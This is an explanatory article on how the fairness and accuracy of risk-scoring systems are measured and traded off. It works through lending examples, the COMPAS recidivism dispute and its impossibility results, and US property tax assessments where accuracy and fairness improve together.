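# Fairness and accuracy in deployed AI systems: when they conflict, and what fairness metrics miss

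## How accuracy and fairness are measured

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether automated systems treat the people they score fairly. Lenders use such systems to predict who will repay a loan, courts to predict who will be arrested again, hospitals to predict who will become seriously ill, and police forces to match faces on camera with faces on file. All of these systems make mistakes, which often affect one sex, ethnic group or age group more than another. Developers can usually reduce the difference, but people have long disagreed about whether doing so reduces accuracy, partly because they use the words "accuracy" and "fairness" for different quantities.

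### From a record to a decision

Most of these systems have the same basic design. A model turns a record, such as a loan applicant's income, debts and past payments, into a score. The score is typically an estimated probability that the applicant will default, based on earlier borrowers whose outcomes the lender already knows. Someone then picks a threshold, the score above which the system acts, and the lender refuses everyone who scores higher. The threshold is chosen separately from the model, so a lender can change who gets a loan without changing the model.

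In *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) give the standard rule for where to set the threshold. If all mistakes are equally bad, the best threshold is a probability of one half, and otherwise it moves. A lender that loses far more on a default than it earns on a repaid loan should start refusing applicants at a default probability well below 50%.

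A label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. Often it is only a proxy, a measurable substitute for what people care about. Courts, for example, care about crime but have records of arrests. In *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, Baumann (2025) imagines a model that predicts reoffending from historical data with maximum accuracy. If police catch reoffenders from some groups less often than from others, the model would predict arrests very well but may not predict reoffending accurately.

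Inputs can be proxies as well. In a segregated city a postcode carries a lot of information about ethnicity, so deleting the ethnicity column achieves less than people hope. Stanford MS&E 125's *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a course chapter, tries this on 5,000 simulated people. A model that saw group membership, repayment ability and a postcode-like variable gave the two groups average predictions 10.5 percentage points apart. A model that saw only the postcode-like variable put them 14.7 points apart. (The comparison isn't quite clean, since the second model also lost sight of repayment ability, but plainly a gap can survive with no group column at all.)

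### One table, several verdicts

Suppose a lender scores 2,000 applicants, 1,000 from Group A and 1,000 from Group B. Its crude model gives only two scores, an 80% risk of default or a 20% risk, and the lender refuses everyone with the 80% score. That high score goes to 500 people in Group A but only 200 in Group B. Suppose the scores are right on average, so that 80 of every 100 people with the high score would default, and 20 of every 100 with the low score.

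| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Refused, would have defaulted (true positives) | 400 | 160 |
| Refused, would have repaid (false positives) | 100 | 40 |
| Approved, defaults (false negatives) | 100 | 160 |
| Approved, repays (true negatives) | 400 | 640 |

Statisticians call this a confusion matrix. "Positive" means having the outcome that the model predicts, even when that outcome is bad, as default is here. Many papers on lending code repayment as the positive outcome, which swaps false positives and false negatives. Barocas and colleagues call this a frequent source of confusion, and error rates are easy to misread without knowing which outcome a paper codes as positive.

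Everything else is division.

- The **base rate** is the share of a group that has the outcome: 500 of 1,000 in Group A, 320 of 1,000 in Group B.
- **Overall accuracy** is the share of decisions that turn out right.
- The **false positive rate** looks only at people without the outcome and gives the share wrongly flagged. Group A has 500 people who would repay, and the lender refuses 100 of them.
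- The **false negative rate** looks only at people with the outcome and gives the share the system misses.
- The **false discovery rate** looks only at the people flagged and gives the share wrongly flagged. In Group A that is 100 of the 500 refusals.

The false positive rate is the number of false positives divided by the number of actual negatives. The false discovery rate is the same number divided by the number of positive predictions. People often confuse the two, and even the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* defines the false positive rate with the false discovery rate's denominator.

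| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 32% |
| Overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| False discovery rate | 20% | 20% |
| Defaults among people scored at 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Defaults among people scored at 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Share refused | 50% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 6% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 50% |

A group fairness metric is a number that compares one of these rows across the groups. Three comparisons come up again and again.

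Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires a system to select or flag the same share of each group. The lender fails this test because it refuses 50% of one group and 20% of the other. US employment regulators have long used a looser version, the four-fifths rule.

Equalized odds requires equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates across groups. Hardt, Price and Srebro introduced the term in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). They wanted a standard that a perfectly accurate model would always meet. Such a model would fail demographic parity here, because it would refuse half of Group A and about a third of Group B. The lender also fails equalized odds, since it refuses one in five Group A applicants who would have repaid, compared with one in seventeen in Group B.

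Calibration within groups requires that a given score mean the same actual risk in each group, and the lender's scores meet this requirement exactly. The lender's overall accuracy and false discovery rate also match between groups. A match in false discovery rates is called predictive parity.

Creditworthy applicants from Group A can fairly complain that they are refused more often than creditworthy applicants from the other group. The lender can fairly reply that refused applicants were equally likely to be bad risks whichever group they came from. Both sides' arithmetic is correct, and only a perfect model could satisfy both while the groups' base rates differ. Researchers proved this during a dispute over COMPAS, a tool used in US courts.

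Philosophers have tried to say which row matters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brian Hedden holds that calibration is the necessary one, because without it the same score would be different evidence about different people. Babic and Johnson King look at whether the decision-maker cares equally about each group, and take the ratio of false positives to false negatives as a sign. The lender looks bad by that test, because it wrongly refuses one person for every defaulter it approves in Group A, but only one for every four defaulters it approves in Group B.

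A single fairness metric can also miss unfair treatment. Barocas and colleagues imagine a company that hires at the same rate from two groups but chooses carefully in one and carelessly in the other. The company meets demographic parity, but the people it hired carelessly then perform worse, and their group gets a bad track record through no fault of its own.

Real data can show the same pattern as the invented table. In *fairmetrics*, a guide to software that computes these measures, Smith, Gao and Gronsbell (2025) trained a model to predict which hospital patients with respiratory failure would die within 28 days. They trained it on 700 of the 1,776 patients in a data set and tested it on the rest. The model was right for 87% of the women and 88% of the men, but it failed to predict the deaths of 38% of the women who died and 62% of the men who died.

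### What "accuracy" can mean

Most people take accuracy to mean the share of decisions that are correct, but a useless model can score high on this measure. A model that predicts that no driver will die on the road next year will be right about nearly every driver. The lender could approve everyone in Group B without using a model and be right 68% of the time.

Mean squared error measures the accuracy of the scores rather than the decisions. It is the average squared difference between each person's score and the outcome (1 for a default, 0 for a repayment), so lower is better. Someone with a score of 0.8 has a squared error of 0.04 if they default and 0.64 if they repay. Both groups have a mean squared error of 0.16. When the scores are probabilities, this measure is also called the Brier score.

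Ranking quality depends only on the order of the scores. It is measured by the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter has a higher score than a randomly chosen repayer, with ties counted as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC is 0.80 for Group A and 0.72 for Group B, so the model is clearly worse for Group B by ranking, although it is equally accurate for the two groups by share correct and by squared error.

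A system can also be judged by how useful it is to whoever runs it. Suppose a lender earns one unit from each repaid loan and loses five on each default. If 80 of every 100 applicants the model labels low-risk repay, the lender earns 80 units from them and loses 100 on the 20 who default. The model is right about 80% of these applicants, but the lender loses 20 units overall and would do better not to lend.

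### Why fairness might cost accuracy

The argument that fairness reduces accuracy starts with the set of all possible decision rules. A fairness requirement excludes some of these rules and adds none, so the most accurate rule that remains can be no more accurate than the best rule in the full set. The highest achievable accuracy stays the same if that best rule, or one tied with it, meets the requirement, and falls otherwise.

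To satisfy demographic parity, the lender would have to close a gap of 300 refusals. It could refuse 300 more low-risk people from Group B, of whom 240 would have repaid, or approve 300 high-risk people from Group A, of whom 240 would default. Either way, it would make 180 more mistakes overall, and accuracy would drop from 80% to 71%. No rule that uses only these scores and group membership can achieve higher accuracy under demographic parity. Equalized odds would reduce accuracy slightly less, by about seven percentage points, but only if the lender decided some cases at random, treating people with identical scores from the same group differently.

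Those two routes to demographic parity have the same accuracy and the same fairness score, but they would affect people very differently. Refusing 300 more people from Group B does nothing for Group A. This is called levelling down, which means closing a gap by making results worse for the better-served group and no better for the other. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026) makes the general point that if nothing can raise accuracy for the worst-off group, the only way to equalize error rates is to add errors for everyone else.

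The argument about the list holds only for the best rule that anyone could build from the available information, and working models are seldom that good. Liang, Lu and Mu (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, describe the boundary as a fairness-accuracy frontier, the set of models that cannot be made fairer without losing accuracy, or more accurate without losing fairness. On a chart with accuracy on the vertical axis and the gap between groups on the horizontal one, good models sit towards the top left, and the frontier is the upper-left edge of everything achievable.

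*Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026) compares several methods on records of US defendants and reports each method's accuracy and a gap in its error rates between groups.

1. Model 1 ignores fairness. Its accuracy is 68.1% and its gap is 0.242.
2. Model 2 pays a penalty for unfairness during training. Its accuracy is 67.8% and its gap is 0.130.
3. Model 3 uses a rival fairness method called KSMOTE. Its accuracy is 60.1% and its gap is 0.203.

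Moving from Model 1 to Model 2 nearly halves the gap between groups and lowers accuracy by less than the margin of error on either model's figure, so the choice between them is not a hard one. Model 2 is more accurate than Model 3 and has a smaller gap, so anyone running Model 3 could improve on both measures by switching. Lawyers would call Model 2 a less discriminatory alternative to Model 3, meaning a model that serves the same purpose about as well (here, better) with a smaller disparity between groups.

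There is no general figure for how often real systems fall below the frontier, as Model 3 does, but it happens easily. Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, proved that for a broad class of fairness measures the frontier depends on the population, the operator's goals and the chosen measure, and not on the programming technique. For these measures, the best rules are always thresholds set separately for each group, which the law may forbid. They also tested a published fairness algorithm on US census data about income, and it fell below the frontier. The comparison was partly unequal, because their own rules used group membership and the algorithm's did not. But the algorithm fell short even where the most accurate rule is identical for both groups, because it did not apply a sharp cutoff.

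The frontier also depends on the inputs, and better inputs push it outwards. Liang and colleagues show that a designer who already has group identity is always worse off discarding any other informative input, whatever their preferred balance of fairness and accuracy. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* points to projects that improved both fairness and accuracy by collecting more data or correcting for bias in the data they had.

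Applying a fairness rule does not guarantee a fairer result. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) tested an off-the-shelf method that adjusts the decision threshold for each group, using eight evaluations ranging from criminal justice to farm loans. The method narrowed the gap in selection rates in 9 of the 14 cases where it started above 20 percentage points, but widened it in 3 of the 4 cases where it started below 5 points. Some of the failures were due to measurement problems. Each of the five failures among the large gaps reversed when Narla either excluded very small groups or set the thresholds on fresh data.

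### What deployment adds

Developers get nearly all such numbers from a test set, which is a batch of old records with known outcomes that they hold back from training. Less outcome data is available once a system is in use. A lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it could fill in only the bottom half of the confusion matrix above and could not calculate its false positive rate.

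A deployed system also has operators, such as judges or caseworkers, who see the score and may or may not follow the threshold's recommendation. Stanford MS&E 125 repeats a warning from the legal scholar Andrew Selbst and colleagues against modelling the algorithm without the institution that uses it.

Distribution shift occurs when the people or conditions a model is used on differ from those it was built on. Narla describes how it could go unnoticed in a credit model that passes its fairness audit at launch. The lender then expands into new regions, and the gap between groups widens past the level that would have blocked the launch. Overall accuracy holds steady on the dashboard, and no alert is raised because the gap is no longer measured.

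Some of the change comes from the decisions themselves, such as whether to grant a loan, but the usual mathematics assumes that a prediction has no effect on the outcome. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) simulated 500,000 applicants using US credit-score data. In one version, borrowers gained 75 points if they repaid and lost 150 if they defaulted, while refused applicants lost 50. On the original data, the lender did best by requiring a score of about 655 from Black applicants. Lowering the requirement to about 580 looked worse for the lender, but one round later it had left the lender better off, with fewer Black applicants refused, because enough of the new borrowers repaid and became safer customers.

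This favorable result comes from a simulation whose designers chose the point values, and it depended on how they defined fairness. It held when fairness meant helping the worse-off group. When fairness meant equal refusal rates, which also made approval harder for white applicants, the lender did best by ignoring fairness.

Valdrighi and colleagues also ran a deliberately pessimistic version, in which scores could never rise and fell only after a default. Policies that approved more high-risk Black applicants now made the lender's decisions more accurate in the second round, because the new borrowers defaulted, their scores fell sharply, and the lender correctly rejected them the next time. However, these policies were never more profitable than the one that ignored fairness.

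## COMPAS: one risk score, two conflicting verdicts on fairness

The best-known dispute over these measures began in May 2016, when the news organization ProPublica published *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation of COMPAS, a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Broward County, Florida, used the score mainly to decide whom to release before trial. *Machine Bias* concluded that the software was biased against Black people. Northpointe, which made the software, replied that a given score meant the same risk for Black and white defendants. Both sides used the same records and were largely right about them.

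### What each side measured

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Most defendants in Broward County answered a questionnaire when they arrived at the jail, and the software turned the answers into scores from 1 to 10. It used more than 100 factors, including age, sex and criminal history, but not race.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters obtained the scores of everyone the county assessed in 2013 and 2014, kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial, and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, leaving out traffic tickets and missed court dates. They treated any score of 5 or more as a flag, because Northpointe wrote in its guide that supervision agencies take more interest in medium and high scores. They had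 two full years of data on 7,214 people, of whom 6,150 were Black or white.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, rearrested | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, not rearrested | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, rearrested | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, not rearrested | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Share of flags that were right | 63% | 59% |

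ProPublica's case rests on the two error rates. Black defendants who were not arrested again were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to have been rated higher risk, and white defendants who were arrested again were far more likely than their Black counterparts to have been rated lower risk.

In its *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe rejected the finding of racial bias. It argued that the score had predictive parity, because a flag was about as likely to be right for either group (last row). If anything, the small gap in that row suggests that the flags were slightly lenient towards Black defendants. Results on the full ten-point scale are similar. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) found that 60% of white defendants and 61% of Black defendants with a score of 7 reoffended.

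The score did much worse on the kind of test Northpointe used when ProPublica compared men and women. About 61% of men rated high risk reoffended within two years, but only 47.5% of women with the same rating did. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, which Broward County didn't use.

(The exact figures deserve some caution. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an important error in the files that ProPublica built to study reoffending within two years. Most of the research below uses ProPublica's data.)

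Dozens of similar scores were in use in the United States by 2016, and Pennsylvania and Virginia allowed judges to consult them in sentencing. Current official counts aren't always reliable. California reported in 2025 that it used no high-risk automated systems of any kind, and then found six, according to CalMatters' *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026).

Prisons use scores too. Michigan scheduled a trial of a new classification system for December 1, 2026, at some of its men's prisons, where a prisoner's security level affects how freely he can move and which programs he can join. *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior* (Cartwright, 2026) reports that officials expect the system to predict violence about 30% more accurately, but didn't explain in their announcement how they calculated the figure. Recidiviz, the nonprofit that built the system, says it follows fixed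 rules and doesn't use AI to classify anyone (Knutsson, 2026, *Is AI deciding who's dangerous in Michigan prisons?*). The mathematics of the COMPAS dispute applies to any method of sorting people by risk, whether or not it uses AI.

### Why both tests could not come out equal

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two sides' numbers depend on each other. A group's base rate is p, its positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flags that are correct, and FPR and FNR are its false positive and false negative rates.

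Take a group of N people. Of these, N × p will reoffend, and the score catches a share 1 − FNR of them, which gives N × p × (1 − FNR) correct flags. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. If 60% of flags are right, for example, there are 40 wrong flags for every 60 right ones, or two-thirds of a wrong flag each. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives. Dividing that by N × (1 − p), the number of people who won't reoffend, gives the false positive rate:

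FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Broward County's base rates are 51% and 39%. If 60% of a score's flags are right in both groups and it misses 35% of reoffenders in each, the false positive rate is 1.04 × 0.67 × 0.65, or 45%, in the first group and 0.64 × 0.67 × 0.65, or 28%, in the second. The whole difference comes from the first factor, which depends only on the base rate.

The designer could set the false positive rate at 28% for both groups and keep 60% of flags correct in each, but the score would then have to miss 60% of reoffenders in the first group and 35% in the second. When base rates differ and PPV is equal, the groups must have different false positive rates, different false negative rates, or both, unless the score never flags anyone wrongly.

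Raising the cutoff doesn't eliminate the gap in error rates. Some critics of ProPublica thought it should have counted only scores of 8 or more as high risk. Chouldechova found that the gap was still large at that cutoff, and ProPublica found that Black defendants were then three times as likely as white defendants to be wrongly rated high risk.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves, without any threshold. They considered three conditions:

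- Calibration within groups. Of the people in each group who score 70%, 70% reoffend.
- Balance for the positive class. Reoffenders have the same average score in each group.
- Balance for the negative class. People who don't reoffend have the same average score in each group.

A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. To see why, suppose a score is calibrated, so each group's average score equals its base rate p. Suppose also that reoffenders average x in both groups and everyone else averages y. Then p = p × x + (1 − p) × y must hold for both groups. If the two values of p differ, the only solution is x = 1 and y = 0, so every reoffender scores 100% and everyone else scores zero.

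Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only when prediction is close to perfect or base rates are close to equal. This limit applies however the scores are produced, even if a judge estimates the risks by intuition. The theorem does not determine which condition to give up, a choice that Amsterdam later faced with its welfare check.

### How much unfairness has to remain

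*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) derives an exact equation for how large the remaining gaps must be, which the impossibility results don't specify. The equation applies to any globally calibrated score for a yes-or-no outcome. "Globally calibrated" means that, for example, 70% of all the people who score 70% have the outcome, though the percentage may differ between groups.

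weighted imbalance + weighted miscalibration = mean squared error × difference in group share

Imbalance is the gap between the groups' average scores among people with the same outcome. Miscalibration is the gap between their outcome rates among people with the same score. The last term is one group's share of the people who have the outcome, minus its share of the people who don't. Each gap is weighted by the fraction of all people who have that outcome or score, multiplied by both groups' shares of those people. The weight is largest where there are many people and both groups are well represented.

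ProPublica's table is enough to work through an example. Of all the flagged defendants in it, Black and white together, 62% were rearrested, compared with 32% of the rest. So give every flagged person a score of 0.62 and everyone else 0.32, which makes the scores globally calibrated. Their mean squared error is 0.226. Black defendants were 66.3% of the people rearrested and 54.7% of the people not rearrested, a difference of 0.116. The right-hand side is therefore 0.226 × 0.116, or about 0.0263. The left-hand side has four parts:

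| Black defendants' figure minus white defendants' figure | Gap | Weight | Gap × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, people rearrested | 0.0594 | 0.104 | 0.0062 |
| Average score, people not rearrested | 0.0644 | 0.132 | 0.0085 |
| Rearrest rate, people flagged | 0.0384 | 0.100 | 0.0038 |
| Rearrest rate, people not flagged | 0.0614 | 0.127 | 0.0078 |
| Total | | | 0.0263 |

The first two rows measure imbalance, which was ProPublica's complaint, and make up 56% of the total. The other two measure miscalibration, which is closer to what Northpointe tested. The split would be different for the full ten-point scale, because reducing it to two scores loses a lot of detail. If someone removed the imbalance without changing the squared error, miscalibration would have to rise to 0.0263. The scores would then understate Black defendants' rearrest risk relative to white defendants' even more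 than they already do.

Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the "total unfairness budget". The group shares depend on who was rearrested, which the score can't change, so the only way to shrink the total is to reduce the error. Suppose the county gave everyone a score of 0.47, the overall rearrest rate. Imbalance would vanish, but the squared error would be 0.249 and the total would rise to 0.0289, all of it miscalibration. The COMPAS flags' total is only 9% lower than that. Halving the flags' squared error would halve their total, to about 0.013.

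The equation also held for real models. Elzayn and Goldin trained four kinds of model on the COMPAS data and three other data sets, gradually giving each model more information about each person. As the squared error fell, total unfairness fell almost exactly as predicted. When they then tried standard fairness software, methods that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase the other. These methods often increased total unfairness too, because they made the models less accurate.

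This is consistent with the earlier argument that a fairness requirement can never raise the best achievable accuracy. That argument takes the available information as given and concerns how much accuracy is lost by imposing one particular requirement. The accounting identity covers a specific combination of measures and shows the benefit of predicting better. "Accuracy" here has to mean squared error, so a model could make more correct decisions without any improvement in the total.

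The total can also hide gaps that run in opposite directions. If a score is harsh on one group's reoffenders and equally harsh on the other group's non-reoffenders, the two gaps partly offset each other. Elzayn and Goldin make clear that this is arithmetic, not a moral claim that one wrong makes up for another. The identity doesn't show which division of the total is ethically right. It also misses unfairness from flawed records, and global calibration may fail when a score is applied to a new population.

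### What parity would have cost in Broward County

Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated how much fairness requirements would reduce public safety. They trained their own model on ProPublica's data for 3,377 Black and white defendants to predict arrest for a violent crime within two years. The model didn't use race, and it ranked defendants slightly better than COMPAS, with an AUC of 0.75 against 0.73.

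They then imagined that the county would jail 30% of defendants, roughly the share COMPAS rated medium or high risk for violence. According to the model, the safest policy was to jail the riskiest 30% regardless of race. This policy would jail 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among defendants with no later arrest for violence, it would jail 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

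For each of three fairness requirements, they then looked for the safest policy that met it while jailing 30% of defendants. They set the thresholds on 70% of the records, measured the results on the rest, and averaged them over 100 random splits.

| Requirement | Estimated rise in violent crime | Share of jailed people who were lower-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 9% | 17% |
| Equal false positive rates | 7% | 14% |
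| Demographic parity among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 4% | 10% |

"Lower-risk" people are those the safest policy would have released. Because the number of jail places is fixed, jailing one of them means releasing a higher-risk person, which accounts for the additional crime.

These percentages are estimates from old records, and no court tried the policies. They refer to violent crime by released defendants, not to all violent crime in the county. The calculation also treats every detention as equally harmful, although jailing a child's only caretaker does more harm than jailing someone with no dependents. None of the three requirements is full equalized odds, which means equal false negative rates as well as equal false positive rates.

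### A different threshold for each group

Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that, for each of the three requirements, the safest policy that meets it uses thresholds that depend on race. This is easiest to see with demographic parity. If the court must jail 30% of each group, it does best to jail the riskiest 30% of each, so the cutoff will be higher in the group with more high-risk people.

The case of equal false positive rates needs a longer argument. Suppose a court has jailed someone with a 20% risk of violence but released two people from the same group, each with a 60% risk. Jailing the first person adds 0.8 expected false positives, and jailing the other two would also add 0.8, or 0.4 each. The court could therefore jail those two instead without changing the group's false positive rate, and the expected number of violent crimes prevented would rise from 0.2 to 1.2. It can keep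 making such swaps until everyone it jails in that group is riskier than everyone it releases. The court is then applying a risk threshold to that group, which may differ from the threshold for another group.

Wilms and Heitz found that the best rule sometimes selects people who score below a threshold and passes over those with the highest scores. Their broader proof also covers partial fairness and principles such as doing the best for the worst-off group.

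This can happen when fairness means equalizing how much each group benefits from the decisions. In one of their invented examples, which they compare to a medical treatment, a person who needs the treatment gains one unit from it and a person who doesn't need it loses one. The provider gains one unit for each correct treatment and loses half a unit for each mistaken one. One group benefits more than the other, and the provider has to narrow the gap. Withholding treatment from someone in the better-off group who is certain to need it lowers that group's benefit by 1 and the provider's gain by 1. Withholding it from someone with a 60% chance of needing it lowers the group's benefit by only 0.2 and the provider's gain by 0.4, so the provider loses twice as much for each unit of the gap closed. The provider therefore loses least by levelling down, turning away the people in the better-off group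 who are most likely to need the treatment.

Such rules don't arise under demographic parity or equal false positive rates, where the best policy still jails the riskiest people in each group. However, Wilms and Heitz cite an earlier proof that such rules can arise under predictive parity, which requires the share of flags that are right to be equal across groups. Northpointe said COMPAS met this standard.

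Even ordinary group thresholds could lead a court to release a Black defendant and jail a white defendant with the same risk. Corbett-Davies and colleagues expected US courts to apply strict scrutiny to such thresholds, the most demanding test under the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. A single threshold avoids this problem by holding everyone to the same standard, which many people would consider the most basic form of fairness.

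Removing race from the data may not stop a model from applying different thresholds to different groups. Wilms and Heitz tested a fairness algorithm on census records. When they required a smaller gap between groups, the algorithm used other inputs as proxies for group membership and applied roughly the group-specific thresholds that their theory predicts. It is unclear whether a law that forbids explicit group thresholds should allow a model that has learned to approximate them.

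### Whether unequal error rates are evidence of unfairness

Corbett-Davies and colleagues argue that error rates are a poor guide to whether a system holds people to different standards. A group's false positive rate depends on both the threshold and how risk is spread within the group. Suppose that 20% of people in each of two groups reoffend and that the court jails anyone whose risk is above 30%. In the first group, 40% of people have a 10% risk, 40% have a 20% risk, and 20% have a 40% risk. In the second group, everyone has a 20% risk. The court jails a fifth of the first group and nobody in the second, so the false positive rates are 15% and zero, even though the base rates are equal, the scores are calibrated, and the court applied the same rule to everyone.

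On this view, the gap ProPublica found exists mostly because more Black defendants in Broward County had high measured risk, partly due to their having more prior arrests. Forcing the error rates to match would mean treating people with equal risk differently.

But the same example can also count against calibration, as Corbett-Davies and colleagues show with their own version of it. The second group's risks might vary as much as the first group's, but a dishonest official might have ignored everything that would tell its members apart. The scores would still be calibrated, and the official could release the whole group and justify it by citing a single neutral threshold. Nobody could detect the trick from the scores and outcomes alone. The researchers found no evidence that anyone had done this on purpose, but carelessness can have the same effect, and they had improved on COMPAS with a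 standard statistical model. They concluded that auditors need to inspect the algorithm as well as its decisions.

A second reply concerns the people who bear the errors. Kleinberg and colleagues note that if non-reoffenders in one group get higher scores than non-reoffenders in the other, they have done nothing to deserve the higher scores. Elzayn and Goldin connect this to the principle of treating like cases alike. A judge can't know in advance who will reoffend, so "alike" has to mean either alike in what the judge can see or alike in what later happens, and most of the disagreement is over which meaning to use.

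Chouldechova considers a simple policy in which flagged defendants get the maximum penalty and everyone else gets the minimum. Among people who won't reoffend, the average difference in penalty between the groups is the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the two penalties. With ProPublica's figures and penalties a year apart, Black defendants who wouldn't reoffend would serve about two and a half months longer on average than white defendants who wouldn't. This is true even if the scores are perfectly calibrated.

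The measured risks are also questionable, because arrests are only a proxy for crime and policing can differ by race. Corbett-Davies and colleagues accept this but think it matters less for violent crime, where the racial mix of people arrested is similar to that of the offenders victims describe.

A county can also reduce the harm without choosing between the two tests. Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest collecting better data, raising the threshold for everyone so that fewer people of any race are jailed by mistake, or replacing jail with community supervision. The US federal courts use their own risk score partly to decide who should get help to avoid reoffending. A false positive in that setting may do a person very little harm, and the people with the most reason to complain could be those wrongly rated low risk, who may not get the help.

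## Property tax assessments: accuracy and fairness improving together

Researchers estimated that each of three fairness requirements would have led to more violent crime in Broward County, but when a US county values homes more accurately, its property taxes usually become fairer too. Owners pay tax in proportion to the county's estimate of their home's value, and counties tend to overvalue cheap homes and undervalue expensive ones. This makes the tax regressive, meaning owners of cheaper homes pay a larger share of their home's value. *Reassessing the Property Tax* (Berry, 2021) found that in the average jurisdiction, the ratio of assessed value to sale price is twice as high for the cheapest tenth of homes as for the most expensive tenth.

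### How a county values a home

A local official called the assessor estimates what each home would sell for. Some assessors start with the cost of rebuilding the home and subtract for wear, while others use the sale prices of similar homes nearby. According to *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, only 16% of assessors' offices in a 2019 survey used a regression model. The rest mostly used tables that give a dollar value to each extra bedroom or square foot, or comparable sales that staff picked by hand. Most often, they avoided models because they believed existing methods work at least as well, although a good deal of research has found otherwise.

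Buyers walk through a house and hire an inspector, but assessors rarely get inside. Some still have detailed records. *Your House Is Worth More Than They Think* (2025) points out that Boston's include kitchen and bathroom style, the number of fireplaces and the quality of the view. But in a 2018 survey, only a third to a half of assessors had used detailed location data in their analyses.

Suppose two houses have the same floor area, age and number of stories. One has a failing roof, stands beside a highway and sells for $200,000. The other has a new kitchen, faces a park and sells for $400,000. If the county records only area, age and stories, its best estimate for both is the average price of houses that match on all three, say $300,000. With a 1% tax, each owner pays $3,000, which is 1.5% of the cheap house's price and 0.75% of the expensive one's.

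Now suppose the county adds neighborhood data and learns that houses of this type average $240,000 near the highway and $360,000 near the park.

| | Area, age and stories only | With neighborhood data |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate for the $200,000 house | $300,000 | $240,000 |
| Estimate for the $400,000 house | $300,000 | $360,000 |
| Tax as a share of price, cheap house | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Tax as a share of price, expensive house | 0.75% | 0.9% |
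| Average percentage error | 37.5% | 15% |
| Price-related differential | 1.125 | 1.05 |
| Suits index | −0.17 | −0.07 |
| Log coefficient | −1 | −0.42 |

The average percentage error measures accuracy. The last three rows are measures of regressivity, and all of them improve here along with accuracy.

- The **price-related differential** is the average ratio of estimate to price, divided by the ratio of total estimates to total prices. Assessors treat anything above 1.03 as regressive.
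- The **Suits index** compares the share of the total assessment that falls on cheaper homes with those homes' share of total value. It is zero for a proportional tax and negative for a regressive one.
- The **log coefficient** is roughly the percentage change in the ratio of estimate to price when the price rises by 1%. A value of −1 means that the estimates don't respond to price at all, and zero means that they are proportional to it.

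These measures test whether people with different amounts of property pay suitably different amounts of tax, which economists call vertical equity. They don't compare groups such as Black and white homeowners. A perfectly accurate assessor would pass all three tests, but perfect accuracy doesn't guarantee that a lender will satisfy demographic parity.

### What happened across US counties

*Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* covers 26 million sales of single-family homes between 2018 and 2023 in 2,844 of the 3,007 US counties. The researchers, who include Berry, bought the records from a data broker and left out foreclosures and sales between people who knew each other.

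The researchers first compared counties' existing assessments. Counties with smaller errors also had less regressive assessments on all three measures, and assessments in 98% of counties were regressive by the log coefficient. This is only a correlation, and the errors and the regressivity measures are both calculated from the same assessed values. The researchers therefore built their own models to see what happened when the information changed.

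For each of 2,059 counties, researchers trained two simple linear models on earlier sales and tested them on the most recent year. One model used three facts about each property, such as its size, construction quality and year of construction. The other used every available fact, between 1 and 12 more. Adding these facts changed both accuracy and fairness by a statistically significant amount in 908 counties, and both improved in 907 of them. The researchers suspect that the one exception is a false positive. The finding that the two gains coincide more than 99% of the time therefore applies only to these 908 counties, 44% of the total.

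A three-fact model is easy to improve on, so the third analysis started from the counties' real assessments. The researchers trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict each sale price from the existing assessment and the date of sale. They then added public Census data about the few blocks around each home, including income, education and unemployment but not race. They excluded states that cap yearly increases in assessments, leaving 1,619 counties. Accuracy and fairness both changed significantly in 238 of these. Both improved in 229 counties, and in the other 9 one improved while the other worsened.

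The conflicts between accuracy and fairness were small. In Queens, New York, the average error fell by 0.9 percentage points while the price-related differential, the fairness measure, rose by 0.003. In Franklin County, Ohio, one of the places where both measures improved, the error fell by 4.4 points and the differential by 0.016.

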